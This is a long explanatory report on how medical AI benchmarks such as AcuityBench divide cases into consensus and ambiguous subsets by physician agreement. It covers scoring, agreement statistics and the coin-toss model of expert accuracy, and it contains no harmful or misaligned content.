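# Splitting medical AI benchmarks by physician agreement: accuracy on settled cases, uncertainty on disputed ones

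## What the split is and what it is meant to achieve

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of cases that researchers use to test how well AI models answer medical questions. Some benchmark builders ask several physicians to label each case independently, then divide the cases by how much the physicians agreed. Researchers mark a model's answers right or wrong on the cases where the physicians agreed, and on the others they assess how well its answers reflect the range of the physicians' opinions.

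Two cases from *AcuityBench* (2026), by Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, show why settled and disputed cases are scored differently. The benchmark tests how well models judge how urgently a person should seek care. In one case, a person with type 1 diabetes has high blood sugar and symptoms of ketosis. This points to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal without hospital treatment. Three physicians, working from specialty guidelines, labelled the case an emergency. A model that suggests an appointment in a few weeks is clearly wrong.

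In the other case, a woman wrote to a medical forum on Reddit after passing through a doorway where there was a bat. Bats can carry rabies, and a bite may be too small to notice. The emergency physicians who rated her post gave answers ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now", and their median vote fell between the two most urgent levels. But a board-certified emergency physician from outside the group later reviewed the case and chose "monitor at home". The disagreement was over whether the bat could plausibly have touched her. If the benchmark had treated the median vote as correct, a model that answered "monitor at home" would have been marked wrong despite agreeing with the outside physician.

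A case's *panel* is the group of physicians who independently label it. The *reference label* is the single answer researchers mark a model against, usually the majority or median of the panel's votes. *Exact-match accuracy* is the share of cases on which the model's answer equals the reference label. The benchmark's builders choose a rule for how closely physicians must agree on a case before a model is marked against a single reference label. Cases that meet the rule form the *consensus subset*, and cases that fail it form the *ambiguous subset*.

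AcuityBench has 914 cases, which Linzmayer and colleagues took from five public datasets of chatbot conversations, Reddit posts, patient messages and short written case descriptions. The task in every case is to choose among four levels of urgency: (A) monitor the symptoms at home, (B) see a doctor within the next few weeks, (C) get an appointment within one or two days, or (D) go to the emergency department now. Twenty board-certified emergency physicians voted on 667 of the cases, with five physicians assigned to each. They agreed closely enough on 450 for these to count as consensus cases, and the other 217 were classed as ambiguous. The remaining 247 cases, including the diabetes case, already had labels that fitted the four levels, so the researchers kept those labels and asked for no new votes. These also count as consensus cases, which brings the consensus total to 697.

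### How often physicians disagree

The AcuityBench panels therefore disagreed too much to set a reference label for about a third of the cases they rated. Physicians in other fields disagree to a comparable degree, and the best-known figures come from pathology. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the reference diagnosis that three leading experts had agreed on. The match was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. When pathologists missed a reference diagnosis of atypia, their reading was more often too mild than too severe.

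The 75.3% needs some care because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included more atypia than pathologists meet in ordinary work, which lowers the figure, and because participants saw only one slide per case. But even the three experts had all given the same diagnosis on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met to discuss the biopsies. On 17 of the other 60, they finally agreed on a different diagnosis from the one the participating pathologists most often gave. A different group of experts might well have produced a different answer key.

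Eye doctors also disagree about which patients need a specialist. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) studied photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A patient with a grade of 3 or higher needs a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, some doctors gave a grade below 3 and others gave 3 or higher.

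Physicians also disagree when judging an AI model's answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes physician judgments on whether a response meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 response-criterion pairs.

These fields should not be ranked by their percentages, because the scales differ and so does the number of physicians per case. HealthBench typically had two physicians per item, while AcuityBench had five per case. A larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter, even if its physicians are no more prone to disagree. Suppose each physician has a 13% chance of giving the minority answer on every yes-or-no item. Two physicians will then split on about 23% of items, while a panel of five will have at least one dissenter on about half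 of them.

### What else a builder can do with disagreement

Researchers have traditionally resolved disagreements between physicians through discussion. The first systematic study of symptom checkers, the websites and apps that advise people on whether to seek care, appeared in 2015 and used 45 vignettes. Two physicians rated each vignette independently and then discussed their disagreements until they had one answer, a procedure that most later studies followed, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*. Some new benchmarks still aim for a single answer to every case. For *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) used the language model GPT-5.5 to draft, review and revise each case, had human reviewers check the doubtful ones, and continued until every case they kept had one resolved label.

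Benchmark builders can also exclude disputed cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) includes a test on HealthBench's conversations about emergency referral, which physicians had sorted into emergency, conditional emergency and non-emergency. The researchers excluded 29 of the 482 conversations because they had no single majority category.

The remaining set is tidier but still contains disputed cases. Linzmayer and colleagues must have started from the same 453 conversations, since the counts in all three categories match. They accepted the emergencies as level D and removed some unsuitable cases. Panels then rated the remaining 230 on the four-level scale, and 61 of these went into the ambiguous subset. Physicians who agree that something is not an emergency may still disagree about whether it can wait two days or two weeks, so excluding cases without a majority on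 the coarser question does little to prevent disagreement on the finer one.

### Where the idea comes from

The split keeps the disputed cases and scores them differently. Researchers working with language data had been moving in this direction for some years before AcuityBench. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the subject its usual name, "human label variation". She argued that a single correct label makes sense for questions on which people agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but often not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She distinguished this variation from errors such as slips of attention, and objected to discarding it, because it carries information about the case. She also listed earlier studies that had reported scores separately by level of agreement, so the basic method is older than its use in medical triage.

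An early example is *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), by Nie, Zhou and Bansal. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, given another, is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from this task and a related one. They then grouped the examples by the entropy of their labels, a measure of how widely the labels spread, and scored models on each group. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the examples with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least.

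Nie and colleagues also compared each model's probabilities with the proportion of people who chose each answer, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A second group of 100 people came within 0.07 of the first group on average, while no model came closer than about 0.21. The most accurate models were not reliably the ones with the smallest distance. This is probably the best early argument for reporting two scores, because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. The models tested, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are now only of historical interest, but the dataset is still in use, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to make the same comparison.

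The same study shows that a small panel can misrepresent how much people agree. Two of its examples had each received five labels in an older dataset, and both votes were three to two for "definitely correct". One example asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is falling to safety. With 100 labels, people split exactly 50 to 50. The other asked whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, and 93 of 100 people chose "neither". With only five votes, a real division of opinion and a near-consensus had looked identical, and in the headphones case the majority was wrong. The labels came from paid online workers rather than physicians, but the same arithmetic applies to five physicians' votes.

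In medicine, the early work had a more practical aim, which was to find the patients who would benefit from a second opinion. Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict from a retinal photograph how much doctors would disagree about it. One of their measures of disagreement was

1 − Σ pₗ²,

where pₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade l. This is the chance that two grades drawn at random from the votes will differ: 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if the doctors divide evenly between two grades. Their best models ranked a high-disagreement image above a low-disagreement one about 78% of the time. If disagreement were only carelessness, unrelated to what the image contains, a model could not do this. Something in the photographs made some of them harder to grade.

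Photographs that divide doctors can still have a right answer. Raghu and colleagues show two examples. All the doctors gave one image grade 1, meaning no retinopathy, while their grades for the other were widely spread. When doctors later discussed the images and agreed on a joint grade, both received grade 1. Physicians who disagree at first can therefore accept the same answer after talking to each other, which is a reason not to treat every ambiguous case as a gap in medical knowledge.

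In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) studied how to score a model when experts disagree. They pointed out that a model's 50% confidence in a diagnosis does not show what proportion of experts would make it. The model may be uncertain about a case on which all experts would agree, or it may have identified a case on which they would disagree. A clinician would need to respond differently to each, so the researchers scored predictions of disagreement separately from predictions of the diagnosis.

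Mimori and colleagues also derived a correction for small panels. If half of all physicians would choose each of two answers, and a model gives each answer a probability of exactly 50%, the model is perfect. But a panel of five physicians cannot divide evenly, so its vote shares will always differ from the model's probabilities. The squared differences, added over the two answers, average 0.1 even though the true error is 0. The correction subtracts this excess and works with as few as two votes per case.

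### The two promises

Linzmayer and colleagues cite Plank, Raghu and Mimori when they explain what their split is for, and they have two purposes in mind.

The split is meant to produce an accuracy score that people can trust. A wrong answer on a consensus case should reflect a model error rather than a doubtful reference label. A score that includes disputed cases can't separate these two causes. This approach depends on physician agreement being good evidence that an answer is correct. It usually is, but a panel can agree on a mistake, and a panel of emergency physicians may share habits that family doctors do not.

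The researchers also want to know whether models' answers reflect real clinical doubt, so they put each case to a model five times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' votes. In the case of the bat in the doorway, a model that answers "go to the emergency department now" every time may be giving defensible advice, but its answers show none of the doubt that divided the panel. Whether this counts against the model depends on why the physicians disagreed. If the case was hard, or the post left out something important, the model's answers should have reflected that doubt. If one physician misread the post, there was less real doubt than the votes suggest.

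## Why disputed cases distort an accuracy score

When five physicians split three to two over a case, two of them are wrong by the majority's standard. A sixth physician with the same training would probably do little better. On a benchmark with many such cases, even an excellent physician will have low accuracy, and accuracy will be a poor guide to how a model compares with a physician. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect by treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin.

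### The coin-toss model

Suppose that a share p of experts would choose the majority label for a case. Another expert with similar training then has a probability p of choosing it too, so this expert's expected accuracy is also p. Over N cases with the same p, the expert's score will vary around p by chance. The typical size of that variation is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 100 cases and p = 0.6, an expert should score about 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The probability of scoring at least 80%, which is four standard errors higher, is about 0.00002. With p = 0.9, that probability is about 0.99. The expert is equally skilled in both examples, and only the agreement among other experts has changed.

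On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip matches the majority label half the time. An expert who matches it with probability p therefore has an expected lead of p − 0.5 over the coin, which is 40 percentage points when p = 0.9 and 10 when p = 0.6. Detecting a lead a quarter as large takes at least 16 times as many cases. At p = 0.5, the expert has no lead. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin flip is bound to match one of them.

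Small tests add to the problem. On ten yes-or-no cases, someone flipping a coin has a 5% chance of scoring at least 80%, while an expert has a 17% chance if p = 0.6. Having more possible answers helps. AcuityBench has four, so guessing is right only 25% of the time, and an expert still does better than guessing at p = 0.5. The expert loses that advantage only as the votes approach an even split across all four levels.

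### The test on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently recorded which of several findings were present in each of 500 X-rays, and their majority vote set the reference labels. The researchers scored three other radiologists who had read the same images, along with four AI models from Google and OpenAI, on nine findings. They reported the scores separately for images on which the five had voted 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2.

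The three radiologists' average accuracy was about 0.95 on cases where the panel was unanimous and about 0.63, close to the predicted 0.6, on cases where it had split 3–2.

An overall score combines these groups, so it depends on how many disputed cases the test contains. For an enlarged heart, the panel split 3–2 on 142 of the 500 images and was unanimous on 162. The coin-toss model predicts an overall accuracy of 0.80, and the radiologists scored 0.81. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the panel was unanimous on 345 images. The model predicts 0.90, and the radiologists scored 0.93. Most of the difference between the radiologists' two scores comes from how often the panel agreed, so the scores alone don't show that these radiologists were worse at judging hearts than at spotting tubes.

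The results for support devices also show how disputed cases can hide a weak model:

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The radiologists' lead shrinks from 26 points on the unanimous images to between 5 and 7 points on the most disputed ones. There are only 50 of these disputed images, so the standard error of a single reader's score is about 7 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The lead disappears on F1, where the radiologists fall from 0.98 to 0.72 and the two models score 0.75 and 0.74 on the disputed images. F1 combines the share of a reader's positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives the reader finds. A researcher who had only those 50 images might conclude that the models recognise devices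 as well as radiologists do, even though the same models were wrong on more than a quarter of the 345 unanimous images.

The paper's enlarged-heart example is weaker. Gemini 3 had nearly the same overall F1 as the radiologists (0.66 against 0.68), but on the 162 unanimous images it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so the F1 scores depend on very few X-rays. The accuracy gap on the same images was much smaller, at 0.91 against 0.98. F1 also depends heavily on how common a finding is. By the paper's formula, a reader who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if half the images are positive, and 0.15 if 1% are. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure for comparing groups of images when the finding is more common in some groups than in others.

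Disputed cases also make it harder to tell models apart. Gemini 2.5 did at least as well as the stronger Gemini 3 on the 3–2 images, and fell behind only where the panel agreed. But these were small groups of images, and the effect is less drastic in larger datasets. On one set of natural language inference examples, with five labels each, four language models had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.89 on the 5,759 unanimous examples and 0.50 to 0.61 on the 1,599 that split 3–2. The differences shrank by almost half, but the models ranked in the same order. Accuracy on disputed cases can still rank models if there are enough cases, but medical benchmarks seldom have that many. AcuityBench, for example, has 217 ambiguous cases.

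A majority label also gives a 6–4 vote the same weight as a 10–0 vote. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) rescored image classifiers on several medical datasets, including CheXpert, using the share of experts who had reported a finding instead of the majority label. Scores fell and moved closer together, and the top-ranked model often changed, so some of the rankings had depended on treating narrow votes as settled.

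### Whether models err where physicians divide

The coin-toss model predicts that scores will be lowest where the panel is most divided. The scale anaesthetists use to classify patients' health before surgery is a good test because it is known for producing disagreement. For *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026), Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues asked 228 anaesthetists in Denmark, England and India to classify the same 20 written cases. The most common answer for each case became the reference label. Four chatbots then classified each case nine times, and the researchers used each chatbot's most common answer.

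Together, the chatbots matched the reference label 95% of the time on cases where at least 70% of the anaesthetists agreed, 91% where agreement was moderate, and 68% where less than 55% chose the most common answer. The article's tables are inconsistent about how many cases belong in each group and how some of the chatbots performed. A recount from its case-by-case listing gives 100%, 89% and 75%. In both sets of figures, accuracy falls as agreement falls, but 20 cases are too few to estimate by how much.

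Dermatologists' results decline in the same way, but human experts sometimes keep their lead. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) tested an image classifier on skin cases from Stanford. Three dermatologists set the reference diagnosis, and a prediction counted as correct if that diagnosis was among the top three suggestions. The researchers scored the diagnoses of Stanford's own dermatologists the same way.

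On photographs taken in clinics, the Stanford dermatologists scored 92% and the classifier 82% when the panel was unanimous. When two of the three panel members agreed, both scored 75%, and when none agreed, the classifier scored 63% and the dermatologists 62%. The coin-toss model predicts this pattern. On photographs taken by patients, however, the dermatologists led by 23 points on the unanimous cases and by 11 points when no two panel members agreed, so a difference in skill can still affect scores when the panel is badly divided. The classifier chose among 419 conditions, so guessing would almost never have succeeded.

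Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in accuracy in battlefield medicine, but their study is weaker evidence about physician disagreement. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* tested whether models could recognise treatments, such as a tourniquet, in video frames. Two physicians reviewed the labels of 88 items. Five models had a mean accuracy of 0.79 on labels that both physicians accepted and 0.65 on labels that both questioned. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 0.28, so the true gap could be negligible. AI models had assigned the labels, so when both physicians questioned one, they were doubting a model's choice, not disagreeing with each other. The result suggests that doubtful labels lower models' scores, but it doesn't show that models make more errors where physicians disagree.

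### How far the assumptions hold

When p is 0.6, a classifier that answers like a randomly chosen expert has an expected accuracy of 60%. Elangovan and colleagues write that this holds for any classifier, human or machine. That is too broad, because a model that always gave the most popular answer would match the majority of a large panel every time, even if only 60% of the panel had chosen that answer.

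The anaesthesia results come close to this. On the cases with the weakest agreement, only about half of the anaesthetists chose the most common class, but by the recount the chatbots matched it 75% of the time. Similarly, on the 76 X-rays where the CheXpert panel split 3–2 over fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 matched the majority 75% of the time, while the three radiologists matched it 60% of the time. Under the coin-toss model, Gemini 3 had less than a 1% chance of scoring that high. This was its best result on nine findings, which makes it less surprising, but p is clearly not a ceiling. A model can beat individual physicians on disputed cases by predicting the popular answer well, which is a different skill from being right about the patient.

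The answer most physicians choose can also be wrong. Researchers can check this with skin lesions because a biopsy can often settle the diagnosis. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found 823 magnified images of skin lesions that all of their neural networks misclassified. They showed six experienced dermatologists 190 hard images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists agreed less on the hard images, with a kappa of 0.275 against 0.456 on the others. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Where the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis, it matched the reference label on 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the others.

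Most of those labels probably came from biopsies. Of the 254 labels on hard images whose source the researchers could trace, 245 had been confirmed by biopsy. The researchers had picked the images because networks failed on them, so 29.6% is far below dermatologists' usual accuracy. But a benchmark that used the dermatologists' majority as its reference label would have marked the correct diagnosis wrong on most of these images.

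Errors in reference labels can distort other comparisons. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), how much AI appeared to help non-experts label medical images depended strongly on whether the reference labels were valid.

The standard error formula assumes that a reader's successes on different cases are independent, but real readers have habits that affect many cases. One radiologist may report every trace of fluid around the lungs, while another mentions only large amounts. The three CheXpert radiologists' overall accuracies on this finding had a standard deviation of 5 points, whereas the formula gives about 1.5 points for 500 images. Three readers are too few for a precise estimate, but individual experts' accuracies probably vary more than the formula predicts.

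The panel and the model may also make the same mistakes. If both miss the same faint sign, the model gets credit for a wrong answer, and if only the panel misses it, the model loses credit for a right one. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that these errors can bias a measured score in either direction.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of p. The panel split 4–1 over pneumonia on 82 X-rays, and on 81 of them the majority saw none. The other three radiologists agreed with the majority 93% of the time, well above the 80% predicted from a 4–1 split, so the one dissenting vote often didn't reflect wider disagreement. But for a partly collapsed lung, they agreed with the majority only 73% of the time on 4–1 votes and 91% on unanimous ones.

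### What a low score can mean

These weaknesses make the coin-toss model's score predictions less precise, but a low score against a divided panel is still weak evidence about skill. When an outside board-certified emergency physician reviewed 20 of AcuityBench's most ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues found that the physician's answer matched the panel's median on only six. Someone choosing among the four levels at random would have up to a 38% chance of matching at least six. Nobody would conclude from this that the physician was guessing. If a model matched six, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had reasoned like the physician or picked at random.

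Claims that a model has equalled a physician need the same care. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three models with individual dermatologists on 78 cases that were less settled than most in the collection they came from. Each dermatologist was scored against the other two on the panel. The best model's first choice matched the remaining pair's top diagnosis 29.1% of the time, and the dermatologists' first choices matched it 28.6% of the time. Both rates were well above chance, given 370 possible conditions. But on a looser measure, which counted a match if any suggested diagnosis appeared on either remaining dermatologist's list, the dermatologists led by 74.4% to 68.4%. The similar scores on the strict measure are therefore poor evidence of equal skill, though 78 cases are also too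 few to be sure of the 6-point gap.

A middling score is just as hard to interpret without knowing how much the panel agreed. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, models matched an expert panel's first choice on 54% to 64% of questions about early breast cancer. If about 60% of the panel typically backed the first choice, the models did about as well as a typical panel member, but if 90% backed it, they did much worse.

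One way to make such scores meaningful is to estimate what a typical clinician would score on the same items. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared a language model with 50,000 simulated clinicians on 100 items. Each simulated clinician's chance of getting an item right equaled the share of real clinicians who got it right. Items that divided the real clinicians therefore lowered the standard the model had to meet. This method works best with many clinicians per item, because with only five, one changed vote moves that item's standard by 20 percentage points.

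## Collecting the ratings and drawing the line

A model's accuracy on settled cases depends partly on how the benchmark's builders decided which cases were settled. AcuityBench's builders collected 3,375 ratings from emergency physicians, combined the ratings on each case into one label, and used a formula to measure how much the physicians disagreed.

### How the physicians voted

Linzmayer and colleagues sent 675 cases to their 20 emergency physicians. Each case received five ratings, so each physician rated about 169 cases on average. Seventeen of the 20 worked in urban emergency departments, and their median experience was seven years. All 20 were co-authors of the paper, which lists its emergency physicians under a single department at Columbia University. Close colleagues probably share some habits in deciding whom to send to hospital, so they may agree with one another more than with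 emergency physicians elsewhere.

With only two physicians per case, a builder learns little more than whether they agree. With five, a builder can roughly distinguish a lone dissenter from a divided panel, and there is always a middle vote if each physician picks a single level. The physicians voted independently, which kept them from deferring to a senior colleague but also from pointing out that a colleague had misread a post.

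The physicians had to judge each case as if a stranger had described it to them, using only that description. The researchers defined the levels by what care a person needs and how soon. A case is level D (emergency department now) if the person needs tests, monitoring or treatment that only an emergency department can provide, and level C (an appointment within one or two days) if a clinic could manage it. Without these definitions, two physicians could agree entirely about a patient and still choose different levels.

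Physicians could choose any of the four levels or one of three boundary labels, A|B, B|C and C|D, which mean that two neighbouring levels are both reasonable. Boundary labels prevent some artificial disagreement, because two physicians who both think that either C or D would be fine may well choose differently if they have to choose one. However, the instructions also recommended these labels to physicians who were "uncertain between two levels", so a boundary vote can come from a physician who is confident that both levels are acceptable or from one who can't decide between them.

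Physicians could also vote Remove if a case had too little information to support even a boundary label. The researchers excluded a case if at least three physicians voted to remove it, which happened eight times. If only one or two did, the researchers dropped those votes and used the rest. A case with three votes for D and two for Remove would therefore count as unanimous, even though two physicians thought it couldn't be judged.

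### From five votes to one label

Linzmayer and colleagues set the label to the median vote in order of urgency, placing each boundary label halfway between its two levels. The median has an advantage over a majority vote because five votes spread over seven labels often have no majority. It also limits the influence of an extreme vote. If one physician chooses A and the other four choose C, the label is still C.

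If one physician had voted Remove, four votes were left, and the two middle votes could differ. When they did, the researchers used the point halfway between them if it was a boundary label, and otherwise the more urgent vote. Two votes for C and two for D therefore give C|D, while middle votes of A and C give C. The second part of this rule favours urgency, which is defensible in triage but not the only option.

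A consensus case is a *clear case* if its reference label is a single level, and a *boundary case* if that label is a boundary label. AcuityBench has 527 clear cases and 170 boundary cases. More than half of the boundary cases (91) are C|D.

### The distance formula and the 0.75 rule

The median says nothing about how far the physicians disagreed, so the researchers measured that separately. They numbered the levels from A = 1 to D = 4. The distance between two votes is the smallest squared gap between any level one physician accepts and any level the other accepts:

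d(a, b) = min (cₐ − c_b)²

Here cₐ can be any level included in vote a, and c_b any level included in vote b. The distance between votes for C and D is 1, between B and D it is 4, and between A and D it is 9. A vote for C|D has a distance of 0 from both C and D, because the physician who cast it accepts both.

Five votes form ten pairs. The researchers averaged the distance over all the pairs and called a case ambiguous if the average was above 0.75. Here is how the rule treats five possible sets of votes:

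| Votes | Sum over the ten pairs | Average distance | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C, D | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.4 | Consensus |
| C, C, D, D, D | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0.6 | Consensus |
| A, B, B, B, C | 6 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 1.0 | Ambiguous |
| A, C, C, C, C | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1.6 | Ambiguous |
| A, B, C, C, D | 5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 26 | 2.6 | Ambiguous |

When all five physicians choose single levels, the formula tests whether all their votes lie within one level of each other. The average squared gap is at most 0.6 if they do, and at least 1.0 if any two votes are two or more levels apart. Any cut-off from 0.6 up to just below 1.0 would therefore give the same result. Using the plain gap instead of its square would also give the same result, since the smallest possible average for a two-level spread would then be 0.8.

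The exact cut-off matters only when some physicians use boundary labels. The votes A, B|C, B|C, B|C and C have an average distance of 0.7, so the case counts as consensus. If one of the B|C votes were a B, the average would be 0.8 and the case would be ambiguous. Linzmayer and colleagues give a reason for weighting large disagreements more heavily, but not for setting the cut-off at 0.75. A later section considers how much the benchmark's results depend on that number.

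### A three-to-two vote can count as consensus

Suppose two of five physicians choose C, an appointment within two days, and three choose D, the emergency department now. The average distance is 0.6, so the case joins the consensus subset. The median is D, so it is also a clear case, and the benchmark marks C wrong even though two of the physicians chose it. Under the coin-toss model in the previous section, another emergency physician would have about a 40% chance of being marked wrong.

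Boundary votes can have the odd effect of holding the model to a stricter standard when the panel is more divided. If one of the three physicians who chose D had chosen C|D instead, the votes would be C, C, C|D, D and D. The panel would be closer to agreement, with an average distance of 0.4, but the median would be C|D, so both C and D would be acceptable rather than only D.

The rule can also be very lenient. Two votes for A|B and three for C|D have an average distance of only 0.6, because the formula measures between the nearest levels, B and C. The case would count as consensus, with C|D as its reference label, even though the votes together covered every level from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

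Physicians disagreed even on some clear cases. The panels had rated 54 consensus cases as A and 96 as D. For a separate experiment, Linzmayer and colleagues looked for panel-rated consensus cases with an average distance of exactly 0, meaning that every pair of physicians had accepted at least one level in common. They found 32 A cases and 73 D cases, so on 45 of the 150 cases at least two physicians had no level in common. This disagreement affected 41% of the A cases, at the low end of the scale, and 24% of the D cases. These figures don't show how many votes were as close as three to two.

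The builders have a good argument for accepting these cases. They wanted the rule to reflect the size of disagreements as well as their frequency, so that a few disagreements spanning several levels could make a case ambiguous. When four physicians choose C and one chooses A, most of the panel agrees, but the dissenter would have the person stay at home while the others want a doctor to see them within two days. A three-to-two split between A and B is more even, but the two choices differ less in practice.

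For the same reason, the ambiguous subset contains few minor disagreements. In all 217 cases, the lowest and highest votes were at least two levels apart, and in 70 of them one physician chose "monitor at home" while another chose "go to the emergency department now".

The formula's weakness is that it treats a disagreement between C and D as no larger than one between A and B, even though a mistake at the top of the scale can keep someone with a life-threatening illness out of hospital. To weight disagreements by their importance to the patient, a benchmark builder could increase the distance between C and D to 1.5. The average for a three-to-two split between C and D would then rise from 0.6 to 0.9, making the case ambiguous, while a four-to-one split, at 0.6, would still count as consensus.

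### Why the agreement figures look so different

Linzmayer and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average distance between two votes on the same case, and Dₑ is the average distance between two votes drawn at random from all the cases. Over the 667 cases that the panels rated and kept, alpha was 0.545. In other words, two votes on the same case were a little less than half as far apart as two votes drawn at random. After the split, alpha was 0.863 in the panel-rated part of the consensus subset and 0.041 in the ambiguous subset.

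Most of the contrast follows from the sorting. The researchers put cases with small distances between votes in one group and cases with large distances in the other, then calculated a statistic from those same distances. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the benchmark has separated settled from unsettled medicine.

This effect is strong even when the votes are random. Suppose five physicians ignored the cases and each picked one of the four levels at random. Alpha over all the cases would be about 0. In roughly 9% of cases, though, all five votes would fall within one level of each other by chance, and the rule would count these cases as consensus. Alpha would be about 0.73 for that group and about −0.05 for the rest. An alpha of 0.863 after sorting is therefore weak evidence that the reference labels are sound.

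The number of cases that passed is better evidence. The panels met the rule on 450 of 667 cases (67%), far more than the 9% expected from random votes. Boundary labels make the rule easier to meet, so the comparison isn't exact, but the physicians were clearly responding to the same features of the cases. The alpha of 0.545 is also informative because the researchers calculated it before sorting the cases by agreement.

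### Cases that never faced the rule

The five source datasets supplied 998 cases, and the researchers excluded 84, all from HealthBench. They screened out 76 before the panels voted, eight because they were in Spanish or French and 68 because they contained too little clinical detail. One of the 68 read only "infant crying 2 hours". They removed the remaining eight after the vote because most members of each case's panel had voted to remove it.

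In all, a lack of information accounts for 76 of the 84 exclusions. It would be unfair to ask a model for one correct level of urgency when physicians can't choose one. But people do send messages like the one about the crying infant, and the right response is usually to ask a question, which AcuityBench has no way to reward. The exclusions also removed many of the cases with the most uncertain facts, so the ambiguous subset is not a full sample of the uncertainty in the source data. This report later examines whether missing information also divided physicians on the remaining cases.

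CARE-Bench, the benchmark by Hua and colleagues, instead makes "ask for clarification first" one of the possible answers. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* tested five models on 135 of its decisions, with their reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. The reference answer was to ask for clarification on 37 of these. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised ten of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised none. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about whether there was enough information, one model found 36 of the 37, but it also asked for clarification on 54 of the 98 decisions that didn't need it. An exclusion rule can hide a serious weakness like this.

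The 247 cases that kept their original labels never faced the 0.75 rule either. By the counts in Linzmayer and colleagues' tables, they include 213 of the 527 clear cases:

| Reference label | Clear cases | Labels from the panels | Labels from the source datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| B: within weeks | 110 | 102 | 8 |
| C: within one or two days | 78 | 62 | 16 |
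| D: emergency department now | 262 | 96 | 166 |
| Total | 527 | 314 | 213 |

The panels of Columbia physicians set nearly all the labels for semi-urgent cases (level B), but only 37% of those for emergencies (level D). A model's accuracy on emergencies therefore depends mostly on earlier researchers' judgments. If the two groups judged urgency differently, a comparison of the model's accuracy between levels would partly reflect that difference.

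The inherited labels also came from different procedures. For 78 written cases, including the diabetes case from the first section, three physicians had worked independently, using medical societies' guidelines. Another 30 cases came from the 2015 symptom-checker study, in which physicians had settled disagreements by discussion. The remaining 139 were HealthBench conversations that physicians had classed as emergencies. Reusing these labels saved 1,235 ratings, and there is no particular reason to think they are worse than the panels' labels. But it is unknown how many of the cases would have met the 0.75 rule.

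The routing also affects comparisons between sources. The AcuityBench panels never rated the 78 guideline-based cases, so none of them is classed as ambiguous, compared with 133 of the 362 patient-written posts from Reddit. Physicians may still disagree about some of the guideline-based cases, since the original labels for 34 of them allowed two neighbouring levels.

### How HealthBench uses physician agreement

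HealthBench, which supplied more than half of AcuityBench's clear emergencies, gave each conversation the emergency category that a majority of physicians chose. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* reports 139 conversations labeled "emergency," 134 labeled "non-emergency," and 180 labeled "conditional emergency," where the need for immediate care depends on something the person hasn't mentioned.

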